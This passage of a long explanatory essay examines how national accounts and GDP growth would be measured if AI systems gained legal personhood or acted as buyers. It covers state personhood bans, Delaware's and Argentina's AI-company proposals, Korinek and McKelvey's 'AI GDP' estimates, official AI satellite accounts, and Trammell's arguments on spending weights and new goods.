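No AI system has legal personhood in the United States, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four states that have ruled it out by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March, and a Kentucky legislator proposed another in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

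The older laws mention AI alongside animals and rivers. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin target AI specifically and would bar it from, among other things, owning property and holding corporate office. Their sponsors are mostly concerned with liability, religion and marriage, but a ban on ownership would also prevent AIs from becoming consumers by the legal test. If the ban worked, it would satisfy one of Korinek's conditions for human survival too.

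According to AI Frontiers, the laws already passed do not address whether AI systems may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. Delaware is exploring this option. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan for an "artificial intelligence company". Nay runs a legal AI firm, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. An AI agent would run the company day to day during a supervised trial. The company could hold and sell property and be sued in its own name, but it would have a single human or corporate member (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). Jenkins (2026) expects a bill in 2027.

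Argentina's government went further in a bill it sent to Congress in May 2026, which proposed "non-human corporations" that could sign contracts and hold assets without having shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) found that even the most autonomous version needed a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. After criticism, the government said in August that it would require a responsible person or legal entity, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still described the proposal as a bill in late September. Companies without shareholders might still be possible under the August requirement, because the person or entity responsible for a company does not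 necessarily own it.

President Javier Milei defended the plan in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), writing that legal personhood "allows an organization to have a net worth", which people can claim against if the organisation cheats them. He also argued that a world of haves and have-nots would "simply grind to a halt" because demand could not keep up with supply. Korinek's model gives a reason to doubt this. A company with its own net worth and no shareholders can also buy things, and machines buying from machines could keep an economy running after most people stop buying much.

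Both plans would create companies, which have no final consumption under the SNA, so neither would add a final consumer. If the AI that serves the bakery became an Argentine corporation without shareholders, its electricity would still be an input and GDP would still be 200. Any profit left after taxes and interest would count as the company's saving.

### What the SNA would have to change

The SNA recognises two main types of institutional unit: households, which consist of people, and legal and social entities, which include companies, charities and governments. A self-owning AI could already qualify as a legal or social entity, since it could own assets, borrow and make contracts. To let it consume on its own account, the SNA would have to admit AIs to the household sector or create a new sector for them.

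The standard would then need to separate an AI's living costs from its business costs. By convention, a person's food and housing are living costs, and a plumber's tools are business costs. An AI might use the same chips and electricity to earn its income and to pursue its own projects. Statisticians could split the cost by the hours spent on each, or count everything the AI needs to keep running as living costs. In the bakery example, the first method adds nothing to GDP because the AI works all the time, while the second adds 20.

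If the accounts treated an AI system as a person, its training would also move from investment to consumption, because the SNA doesn't treat people as assets and counts their schooling as consumption. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and becomes obsolete evenly over two years. While it counts as property, its depreciation lowers NDP by 50 a year. If it counted as a person, it would leave its owner's balance sheet and that deduction would stop, even though the model would become obsolete just as fast.

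Agencies would also have to decide whether to count AIs in the population when calculating GDP per head. Leaving them out would attribute the AIs' consumption to people, much as the slave-economy accounts divided output among free people only. Including them would make the average depend on how many copies were running on the day of the count. Agencies would also have to apply any new rules to past years, or the bakery economy would appear to grow by 10% in the year of the change.

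## What does a separate GDP for AI measure?

AI can have separate economic accounts without being treated as a consumer. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose measuring AI as if it were a country, with all data centres and AI research labs on one island. The island imports electricity, labour and chips from the human economy. It exports inference, meaning the answers and other work that finished models produce, and it invests in new models.

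Korinek and McKelvey call the island's gross domestic product "AI GDP". They estimate it at about $251 billion for the United States in 2025, close to the revenue of the country's passenger airlines. After adjusting for quality, they find that it grew by about 2,600% a year in 2024 and 2025. Korinek had used a similar island in his comments on Davidson's report and had also treated machines as a separate group in his absorption framework. His work with McKelvey, who is at the Bank of Canada, adds data.

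### The island's accounts

A country's GDP is its consumption plus investment plus exports minus imports. Nobody on the island counts as a consumer, so the first term is zero. Chips and data centres add to the island's investment, but they come from the human economy and so subtract the same amount as imports. What remains is

AI GDP = model training + AI services − power − labour

No agency records how much Americans spend on AI computing, so Korinek and McKelvey infer it from electricity use. They start from projections of data centres' power use, work out how many hours each type of chip could run on that power, and multiply the hours by the chip's rental price. This gives $37 billion for 2023, $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025. A second estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, is broadly consistent with these figures once they allow for its wider coverage.

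| Component, 2025 | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | 109.58 | Half of all AI computing |
| AI services | 164.38 | The other half, plus a 50% markup |
| Power | −11.90 | Electricity use at industrial prices |
| Data-centre labour | −0.38 | Assumed staff per unit of rack space |
| AI services labour | −10.96 | 10% of inference computing |
| AI GDP | 250.72 | |

The $164 billion for services is what the computing would have earned at a normal markup, not what customers paid. It therefore includes free chatbots, which ordinary GDP largely misses when investors cover the losses. Korinek and McKelvey see including them as an advantage of their method, but it also means that AI GDP isn't strictly a subset of official US GDP.

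Treating labour as an import is a bigger departure from ordinary practice. In the bakery economy, the island would consist of the data centre and the AI firm. It exports services worth 60 to the bakery and 20 to households, and imports electricity worth 20 and labour worth 24, so AI GDP is 36. The two firms' ordinary value added is 60, which includes the 24 in wages. AI GDP leaves the wages out, so it equals the firms' combined profits.

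AI GDP is therefore close to a measure of the income, before depreciation, of whoever owns the chips and models.

The measure does not treat AI systems as consumers either. If the island's AIs counted as residents who consumed their electricity, the $11.9 billion would be added as consumption and subtracted as an import, and AI GDP would be nearly $263 billion.

### How the quality adjustment works

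AI suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Korinek and McKelvey use weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Other economists had sorted the models into tiers by benchmark performance, and Korinek and McKelvey follow the price of the cheapest model in each tier. A new tier enters the index only in the month after it first appears, so the arrival of a better model doesn't itself count as a price cut. By this measure, the price of a token at fixed capability fell by about 97% a year, or by a factor of 35.

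Newer models also write longer responses to benchmark questions. Length grew by a factor of about 2.2 each year, which offsets part of the saving from lower token prices. If answering a set of questions cost $35 one year, answers of the same length would cost $1 the next year, but the longer answers would cost $2.20, a fall of 94%. By comparison, falls of 20–30% a year are outliers in official quality-adjusted prices for technology sectors such as semiconductors.

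Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold in 2025. Since each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much, real inference output rose about 39-fold.

Training improved more slowly. Spending on it also rose 2.4-fold, and because chips had become more efficient, the money bought 3.1 times as much physical computing. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given performance by about two-thirds a year, so each unit of computing achieved nearly three times as much. Real training output therefore grew to almost nine times its earlier level.

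| Growth in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 142% |
| Physical computing | 214% |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 788% |
| Inference, adjusted for quality | 3,754% |
| AI GDP, nominal | 145% |
| AI GDP, real | 2,658% |

Korinek and McKelvey also report growth of 2,271% for AI production, which combines training and inference before subtracting imports. This figure is the simple average of 788% and 3,754%. The Fisher index, a formula that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses for real GDP, would give about 1,750% for the same two numbers, though the choice of formula hardly matters at ordinary growth rates. Korinek and McKelvey do use a Fisher index for AI GDP itself, and the result is higher mainly because the island's imports of power and labour grow much more slowly than its output.

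### Can AI GDP be larger than US GDP?

Two years of this growth multiplied real AI GDP by 744, from $42 billion to $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars. The whole US economy produced about $28 trillion in 2023. Subtracting AI GDP from US GDP in 2025, both at 2023 prices, would leave the human economy with negative output.

The $31 trillion is roughly what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, and nobody would have bought that much at those prices. Suppose a law firm paid $1 each in 2023 for AI summaries of its 100 most important documents. By 2025 a summary costs 0.4 cents, so the firm orders 100,000 of them for $400. At the 2023 price, they would have cost $100,000. But the firm could have had all those documents summarised for $1 each in 2023 and chose not to. If its needs have not changed, the extra summaries are worth less to it than $1 each, and many may be worth barely more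 than 0.4 cents.

The same index can be expressed in 2025 dollars, which makes AI GDP $251 billion in 2025 and only about $340 million in 2023. The growth rate is the same, but AI GDP no longer exceeds US GDP. The real figures can therefore show how fast AI output has grown, if one accepts the quality adjustment, but not how large AI is relative to the rest of the economy. The nominal figure is the right one for that comparison, and it was less than 1% of US GDP in 2025.

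### From benchmarks to final output

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. People may use a powerful model for a simple task, or use AI where it helps only slightly. The economist Timothy Taylor similarly argues on his blog, Conversable Economist, that quality adjustment tracks changes in what producers make but does not directly account for how much buyers value those changes. Extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and little after it.

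This criticism is stronger for the extra output that the adjustment implies, as with the law firm's 100,000 summaries, than for price cuts on an unchanged product, where existing buyers certainly gain from paying less.

Better AI services may also leave GDP unchanged because of how it is calculated. Suppose the AI firm's services to the bakery double in quality at no extra cost. Measured at the old prices, the services rise from 60 to 120. The AI firm's real value added rises by 60, and the bakery's falls by 60 because the services are one of its inputs. GDP rises only if the bakery makes more or better bread. AI GDP would include the AI firm's gain but not the bakery's loss, which would appear in the human economy's accounts.

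Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvement had passed directly into final output. They present this as an upper bound, and the true effect was probably far smaller. Official US growth was under 3% in both years, so the correction for 2025 would more than double it. If firms had produced that much more, some of it should have shown up in their sales or in the hours they needed. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. This evidence isn't decisive, because productivity statistics would also miss improvements that deflators miss.

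In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) distinguish AI capabilities from economic output. They believe AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider GDP growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are not responding to AI GDP in particular, but if they are right, the real growth rate of AI GDP could stay in the thousands of percent with little effect on GDP.

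### The assumed split

Korinek and McKelvey found very little data on how companies divide computing between training and inference. They assume an even split, based on anecdotal accounts. The table below shows what other splits would imply for 2025, keeping their other assumptions and applying the same split in every year.

| Share of computing used for inference | Nominal AI GDP | Real growth in AI production |
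|---|---|---|
| 25% | $229 billion | 1,530% |
| 50% | $251 billion | 2,271% |
| 75% | $273 billion | 3,012% |

The nominal total changes by only 9% in either direction, because a dollar of computing counts in AI GDP however a company uses it. Real growth nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

The method also works only if suppliers' profit margins stay about the same, because it combines spending on computing with the prices that customers pay. If competition squeezed margins, part of the fall in token prices came from lower profits instead of greater efficiency, and the method overstates real growth. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, and say they cannot rule out shrinking margins.

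The broad finding that AI output is growing very fast still holds, because physical computing tripled each year even without any quality adjustment.

### If the island made its own chips

AI GDP treats AI systems as a separate economy, which currently gets its hardware from the human economy. A boom in data-centre construction therefore adds nothing to AI GDP until the chips are running, just as imported hardware adds nothing to a country's GDP until it is used in production.

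AI GDP would include chip production if AI systems designed and built chips in factories without human workers. Those factories would be on the island, so their chips would count as investment with no matching import to subtract. In the bakery economy, the data centre buys chips for 30 from off the island, and AI GDP is 36. If the chipmaker moved onto the island and employed nobody, AI GDP would be 66, although people would receive the same bread and AI services.

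Big technology companies' capital spending in the first three quarters of 2025 was more than $275 billion, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. That exceeded AI GDP for the whole year. If the island had made even half of what that money bought, AI GDP would have been more than 50% higher.

Today's AI GDP consists mostly of services to the human economy, and model training makes up much of the rest. An island that made its own hardware could increase its GDP by building machines to build more machines, like the robot economy, without exporting more. A GDP series that spans this change would need a break or a separate line for hardware made on the island. Otherwise, readers could mistake chip production moving to the island for a jump in what AI does for people.

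Replacing human workers has a similar but smaller effect. If AIs took over the engineering work behind AI services, the $11 billion of imported labour would disappear and AI GDP would rise by that amount, less the cost of any extra power the AIs used.

### The case for a second measure

Korinek and McKelvey want AI GDP to complement ordinary GDP, which they think still tracks economic welfare from a human perspective. They accept that computers and internet services were mismeasured, but by too little to explain slow productivity growth. Those technologies mostly helped people work or filled their leisure, so human time limited how much they could add. That limit would weaken if AI replaced human labour.

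They also expect the relevant price comparison to change. AI now competes mainly with slightly older AI, and prices collapse. Once it competes with human workers, its price might fall more slowly, and growth in capacity could show up in GDP suddenly. A central bank that had watched only the usual statistics would be unprepared, and a finance ministry might not notice in time that wages, its main tax base, were shrinking. They argue that the gains cannot be shared if they cannot be seen in the statistics.

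This is a good argument for collecting data on AI, though it supports some of their numbers more than others. A government deciding how to tax AI needs to know how much money the owners of chips and models make, and nominal AI GDP is a reasonable first estimate of that. The $31 trillion doesn't help with this because nobody earned it. For early warning, physical computing capacity is easier to interpret than quality-adjusted output and doesn't depend on benchmarks.

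AI is not quite as invisible in GDP as Korinek and McKelvey suggest. They attribute its invisibility partly to falling prices, which they say keep nominal revenue growth moderate, but their own nominal series grows by 145% a year. AI is hard to see in GDP largely because it started from almost nothing.

A reader of the newsletter Import AI objected that GDP already adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what value AI adds that none of these captures. GDP does miss some value, such as free services and unmeasured improvements. Otherwise, the reader is right that AI GDP mostly regroups value that GDP already includes. That can still be useful, as when statisticians publish separate figures for tourism.

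Jack Clark wrote enthusiastically about AI GDP in his newsletter, Import AI, comparing the AI economy to the unseen shark in *Jaws*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Korinek now works at the company's Anthropic Institute. Korinek did the research in his other posts, at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and Clark writes that most of it predates Korinek's move to Anthropic. Anthropic sells the services that AI GDP counts, so readers have reason to check the assumptions. The main ones are public and easy to change.

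### What official statisticians are building

A satellite account is a standard way for statistical agencies to track an activity that cuts across industries. It uses the concepts of the national accounts but regroups the figures around one subject. The BEA has made several, including accounts for outdoor recreation and the digital economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains how the BEA could make one for AI. Statisticians would choose the relevant products in the supply and use tables, estimate how much of each is AI, then calculate value added and employment by industry.

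The second step is the difficult one. The American tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category solely for AI. They group AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. The bureau would have to rely on company reports or buy private data, and it has no official price data for AI products. Changing government surveys to fill these gaps would take many years, according to Highfill and colleagues. Unlike AI GDP, this kind of account would include the wages of people who make AI.

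Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has begun work on a "thematic account" for AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* (2026) identifies several product categories relevant to AI and follows the core principles of the national accounts. The ONS says the account's statistics are not yet official. It still has to determine what counts as AI and who owns assets that multinational companies use across borders.

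In a separate 2026 article, ONS explains that it cannot identify data centres' investment or output because it classifies each reporting business by its main activity. If a property company owns a data centre, the investment may appear under real estate. A new industrial classification will not solve this, and the national accounts will not use it before 2031.

Other official estimates set different boundaries for what counts as AI activity. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counts companies instead of products. It finds more than 5,800 AI companies, with combined revenue of £23.9 billion and value added of £11.8 billion. An OECD working paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), estimates AI investment in EU countries and includes spending on skills, which the SNA doesn't treat as an asset.

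Beijing has chosen to count tokens. Beijing Youth Daily's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026 the city issued measures to promote AI agents, including support for the "token economy". A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *第一个给智能经济发明GDP的城市出现了……* (2026) ("The first city to invent a GDP for the intelligent economy has appeared"), notes that the municipal statistics bureau is among the departments responsible. The planned indicators cover the quality of the intelligence, the volume of calls and how efficiently tokens turn into results.

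Tokens are easy to count, and China's daily use rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. But a million tokens can contain a brilliant proof or a lot of filler, as Huxiu observes. The city also encourages districts to try out vouchers for buying tokens, which might lead companies to make pointless calls and pad their prompts. To discourage this, the measures encourage suppliers to charge for value instead of volume. Token counts also may not be comparable. Beijing Youth Daily reports more than 180 trillion a day for the chatbot Doubao alone in the first half of 2026, so either use was growing extremely fast or this figure and the national one count different things.

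Neither the British nor the Chinese plan, as described so far, separates use by people from use by machines. The British account mainly concerns types of product. Supply and use tables could eventually show how much AI households and firms each buy, but a firm's purchase might serve an employee or an agent working alone. Beijing's indicators do not make this distinction either. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, its digital economy plan for 2026–30, sets a target of 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour by 2030, up from 5 million in 2025, with tokens sent between agents counted the same as tokens read by people.

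AI GDP does not separate output used by people from output used by AI systems either. The measure covers an AI economy defined by its computing, whoever uses the output. AI tools that help develop new AI stay within that economy, but all other AI output counts as an export to the human economy, even when the customer is an AI-run firm selling to other AI-run firms. To find out how much AI output reaches people, statisticians would need records of whether a person or a program made each request. They would also need to trace programs' requests back to any person they served, since an agent may call a model a thousand times to plan one person's holiday.

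## How does growth change with whose spending sets the weights?

Real GDP growth is an average of how fast the quantity of each final good grows, weighted by the good's share of final spending. The economist Philip Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, gives the formula for consumer goods in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026):

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is its share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending and people get 1% more of it, that adds 0.2 percentage points to real growth. The same averaging works for investment goods. The shares depend on which purchases the accounts treat as final, so counting AI systems as final buyers would change measured growth even if production stayed the same.

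### Goods for people and goods for machines

Suppose the quantity of goods for people grows by 2% a year and the quantity of goods for machines grows by 100%. If machine goods take a share w of final spending, then

g = 2% × (1 − w) + 100% × w

| Machine goods' share of final spending | Growth by the formula | Growth by a Fisher index |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 29% | 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 51% | 43% |

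People get 2% more in every row. The formula is exact only for small changes, and a doubling is too large for it, so the last column uses the Fisher index, which averages growth at last year's prices with growth at this year's. The column holds machine goods' share of spending constant across the two years, which means their price must roughly halve relative to other goods. On this index, growth reaches 30% when the machine share is about 36%.

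Reclassifying purchases can change the spending weights, and therefore measured growth. Suppose final spending consists of 95 on goods for people and 5 on chips, while AI systems use another 90 of computing and electricity that the accounts treat as inputs. If output of goods for people grows 2% a year and output of the other goods doubles, growth weighted by spending shares is 6.9%. If statisticians then count the AI systems as consumers, final spending becomes 190, half of it on chips, computing and electricity, and growth is 51%.

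Counting AI systems as buyers could also bring measured growth below the threshold for an explosion. Suppose an economy with final spending of 100 is growing by 51% a year. Statisticians then start counting another 100 that AI systems spend on energy, whose supply grows by only 2% a year. Measured growth falls to 26.5%.

Outdated weights can make measured growth much higher. Until 1996, official US statistics valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) applies this method to US growth in 1998 and gets 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices, because the older prices give computers a much larger weight. The United States now updates the weights every period and links the growth rates into a chain. This solves the problem of choosing a base year, but statisticians still have to decide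 whose purchases to include.

### The same economy from the machines' side

Korinek pointed out that an economy's measured growth rate could depend on whether human or machine spending sets the weights, because humans and machines buy different things. Much of what people buy, such as care and schooling, takes a lot of human labour to produce, while machines mostly use hardware and electricity. Korinek argued in 2018 that as long as this difference holds, the price of the machines' basket falls faster than the price of the human basket. Real growth and real interest rates are then higher when measured with the machines' basket.

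Suppose the price of computing halves in a year while other prices stay the same. A person who spent 20 of an income of 100 on computing can now buy last year's basket for 90, so the same income buys 11% more. A machine that spent 80 of an income of 100 on computing can buy its basket for 60, so the same income buys 67% more. If each had lent 100 at 5% interest for that year, the repayment of 105 would buy the person 17% more than the original 100 did, and the machine 75% more.

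The Darden School of Business article *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's estimate that the machines' economy grew at double-digit rates over about a decade while the human economy almost stagnated. The article doesn't show the calculation, so the estimate is better read as an illustration than a measurement.

Korinek's condition might not last. If robots took over care and schooling, the human basket would contain much less human labour and could quickly become cheaper. Machines, meanwhile, might bid up the price of energy and land. Growth could then be faster when measured with the human basket than with the machine one.

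### Richer buyers already count for more

Ordinary growth statistics give more weight to people with more money. Suppose one person earns 90 and gets a 10% rise, while another earns 10 and gets no rise. Total income grows by 9%, but the average of the two people's growth rates is 5%. Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020) compare these two measures in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy*, calling the income-weighted rate "plutocratic" and the equally weighted rate "democratic". They want governments to publish both, since the plutocratic rate describes total capacity and the democratic rate is closer to what a typical citizen experiences.

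The two rates can differ a good deal. *A Democratic Measure of Household Income Growth* (2018) finds that British household incomes grew by 0.52% a year between 2005/6 and 2015/6 with plutocratic weights, but only 0.20% with democratic ones. According to ESCoE's *Developing democratic measures of income growth* (2025), this work led the French statistical office to plan an experimental indicator that gives each category of household equal weight.

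Equal weights are designed to stop a rich minority from dominating average growth. If the population included AI systems, which are easily copied, they could outnumber people and dominate the average instead. Suppose 100 people together receive half of all income and 10,000 AI systems receive the other half. Each person's real income grows by 2% and each AI system's by 100%. Income weights give growth of 51%, as in the table. Equal weights give 99% if AI systems are included and 2% if only people are counted.

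### When real GDP is well behaved

Averaging growth rates by spending share makes sense if we can use the result to judge whether buyers are better off. Trammell argues that we can do so reliably only if preferences are common and homothetic, meaning that everyone has the same preferences and, at fixed prices, keeps the same budget shares as they grow richer.

Under these conditions, a single function U can rank everyone's possible purchases. Doubling every quantity doubles U, although this doesn't mean that anyone is twice as happy. People buy goods until relative prices match the relative benefit of having a little more of each, so the price pᵢ is proportional to Uᵢ, the increase in U from one more unit of good i. If xᵢ is the quantity of good i, then

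g = Σpᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σpᵢxᵢ = ΣUᵢxᵢgᵢ / U = growth of U

The middle step uses Euler's theorem, by which ΣUᵢxᵢ equals U when doubling all the quantities doubles U. Real consumption therefore rises exactly when buyers are better off. It also depends only on what they consume now, not on the order in which goods became more plentiful.

Real people don't meet the conditions. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. Statisticians could in principle correct GDP for free software, home cooking or better weather by estimating what people would pay for them, but there would still be no single U for the index to track.

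Trammell argues from differences among people and the arrival of new goods, and he doesn't discuss AI systems as buyers. But his conditions imply that including them would make the problem worse if their wants were very different from people's. An AI that spent everything on chips and electricity would never divide its spending the same way as someone who also needs food. A growth rate of 51% that averages the two might not be accurate for either.

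### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example starts with an economy that produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food in a day, and the same is true of music.

As food becomes abundant, an extra meal is worth less, so people spend a growing share of their money on quartets. When quartets make up a quarter of spending, real growth is 4%. When they make up nine-tenths, it is 1.4%, and in the long run it approaches 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented quartets, even though people have just as much food and the music as well.

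In *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), the same two goods compete for a fixed supply of labour. Real GDP in the world with quartets can again eventually be lower by any amount, even though people there are better off.

The example also shows that real GDP is path-dependent, meaning it depends on how an economy reached its present state as well as on what it now produces. Suppose quartets average half of spending for 50 years, so that growth averages 3%. Real GDP rises about 4.4-fold, compared with 11.5-fold in a country that never had quartets. If the musicians then stop playing, their country's GDP falls further below the other's. Both countries now produce only food, and 11.5 times as much of it as at the start, but their GDP figures differ by a factor of more than two and a half.

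AI buyers could have a similar effect on real GDP in the opposite direction. In the earlier economy where machine goods take half of final spending and growth is 51%, chained real GDP after ten years is 62 times its starting level. If the country then shuts down all its AI systems and stops making goods for them, GDP halves at the previous year's prices, to about 31 times the starting level. People have only 22% more than they started with, which is also how much real GDP would have risen in a country that had the same goods for people but never had machine buyers.

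Trammell accepts that GDP is useful for many comparisons. Countries with higher GDP are usually more prosperous, and within one country the years and decades with higher GDP are usually better. His argument is about comparisons between possible futures with different technologies. If someone in 2046 could phone to tell us which of two futures had happened, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

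### Prosperity without GDP, and GDP without prosperity

An earlier essay, *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025), gives a more dramatic example. Output of good 1 grows by 2% a year until a breakthrough automates production and makes good 2 possible. Productivity in both goods then rises by 30% a year for 14 years. People already have nearly as much of good 1 as they want, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2, which eventually accounts for 66/67 of spending.

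Productivity in good 2 then stops rising, while output of good 1 starts to double every year. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Real GDP growth is 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is lower than before automation. Growth would have been 100% without good 2, even though good 2 made everybody much better off.

Jess Riedel objected in the comments that this was basically Baumol's cost disease, in which slow-growing goods take up a growing share of spending. In Riedel's version, good 2 was available all along and growth still slowed, so the result came from people's preferences rather than from automation. Trammell largely agreed about the mechanism. He replied that people usually invoke it when discussing jobs that only humans can do, whereas new goods can slow growth even when machines do everything. He added that he would be surprised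 if this effect alone outweighed the boost from automation, and that new goods whose output grew unusually fast would raise growth instead.

Riedel also thought that slow growth after full automation would imply that "the beings controlling the economy" had odd wants. If some of them wanted to build planet-sized computers and explore Andromeda, their demand would be hard to exhaust. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes the opposite case, in which automation moves wealth from workers, who spend most of their income, to owners who already have nearly all they want. Growth could then turn negative. AI buyers with unlimited wants might prevent that, but the restored growth would be in what AI systems buy.

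Trammell's later essay extends the new-goods argument to an endless series of inventions, with books as the example. Anyone can now open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but a free book has no share of spending, and readers now spend their money on new books. In his model, every good eventually becomes unlimited, yet measured growth stays constant. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) similarly explains stable GDP growth by a constant number of new goods arriving in each period. Prosperity could therefore rise extremely fast while GDP growth stayed modest.

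GDP could also grow explosively without a matching rise in prosperity. A good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or historical artefacts, could come to dominate spending and hold growth down. If beaches did so, a government could sharply raise real GDP growth by banning people from renting them out, since only fast-growing goods would be left in the average. People would be worse off, though, because they could no longer rent a beach.

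Trammell's rough estimate of growth under full automation starts from the robot growth rule, in which growth depends mainly on how fast machines can reproduce. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so he takes growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's as a natural central case. But he is so unsure how wants would change in such a rich world that his middle 50% range for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, leaving a one-in-four chance of a peak below that range.

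He also sees a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply holds growth below ten times today's rate permanently. Together these give

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2

Since world output now grows by about 3% a year, this amounts to even odds that growth never passes the 30% threshold for long. He counts a peak in growth only if it lasts long enough for GDP to grow about tenfold. The argument that GDP and prosperity can diverge rests on arithmetic rather than on these odds, which are personal guesses.

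He suggests using different measures for different questions, such as energy use to measure how fast civilisation is consuming the universe's resources. For living standards, Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life, which Hornbeck and Logan also used to estimate the cost of enslavement. They add its growth rate to the rate at which people discount the future, then subtract the interest rate. By their main estimates, Americans' lifetime welfare has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about twofold by a standard method. An error of one percentage point a year in any of the three inputs would change the total by a factor of about 2.3. The estimates cover only people, because nobody has comparable evidence of what an AI system would pay to keep running.

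### Growth per head

Growth per head depends on who is counted in the population. Suppose total output rises tenfold and the number of AI systems rises a hundredfold, while the number of people and their total consumption stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People | 100 | 100 |
| AI systems | 100 | 10,000 |
| Output per person | 10 | 100 |
| Output per head, counting AI systems | 5 | 0.99 |
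| Consumption by people | 500 | 500 |
| Consumption per person | 5 | 5 |

If this takes eight years, output per person grows by 33% a year, fast enough to count as explosive, while output per head of the combined population falls by 18% a year. People consume exactly what they did before, which neither figure reflects.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which falling computer prices cause this divergence. World output grows by 4.3% a year before machines can replace human workers and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. Because companies can make new machine workers as fast as they want, wages fall with the price of computers, which halves every two years. Output per worker, human or machine, also halves every two years, so the workforce must grow about fivefold in that time. Hanson calls this Malthusian, and wages might drop below what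 a human needs to survive. But income per human could rise rapidly if people kept a fixed share of the capital.

Counting AI systems as part of the population would make this economy appear to be getting rapidly poorer, even if every human in it were getting rich. Consumption per human avoids this problem. Unlike output per human, it also excludes goods that only machines use, but it leaves out anything that today's investment may later provide for people.

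## Is investment still growth if people never consume the results?

Economists count investment because they expect it to provide consumption later. If they counted only what people consume today, a country would look richer when its bakeries stopped maintaining their ovens and the owners spent the money on bread. The accounts therefore include new ovens at the price the bakers paid. In 1976 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that, under strict conditions, this price exactly measures the future consumption the investment will provide.

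### Weitzman's theorem

Weitzman (1976), in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy*, was concerned with net product, which is consumption plus net investment. He showed that it equals the constant stream of consumption with the same present value as the future the economy will actually deliver. His later essay *Some Theoretical Connections Among Wealth, Income, Sustainability, and Accounting* (2016) gives the formula as

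Y = C + P₁I₁ + … + PₙIₙ = rW

Y is net product and C is consumption. Each I is net investment in one kind of capital, and each P is the price of that capital measured in consumption goods. W is wealth, the present value of all future consumption, and r is the interest rate.

The proof calculates the yearly growth in wealth in two ways. First, wealth earns interest and pays for consumption, like a bank account, so it grows by rW − C a year. Second, wealth grows as the economy adds capital. In a competitive market, the price of a machine equals the present value of the extra consumption it makes possible, so the yearly growth in wealth equals the value of net investment. Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula.

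Suppose an economy has a net product of 100, the interest rate is 5%, and each unit invested adds 0.05 a year to net product forever. In the first year people consume 80 and invest 20, which raises net product to 101. If they then consume all 101 every year, the present value of their consumption is 80 + 101/0.05, or 2,100. Consuming 100 every year from the start has the same present value, 100 + 100/0.05. The two are equal because the extra 1 a year has a present value of 20, the same amount people gave up in the first year.

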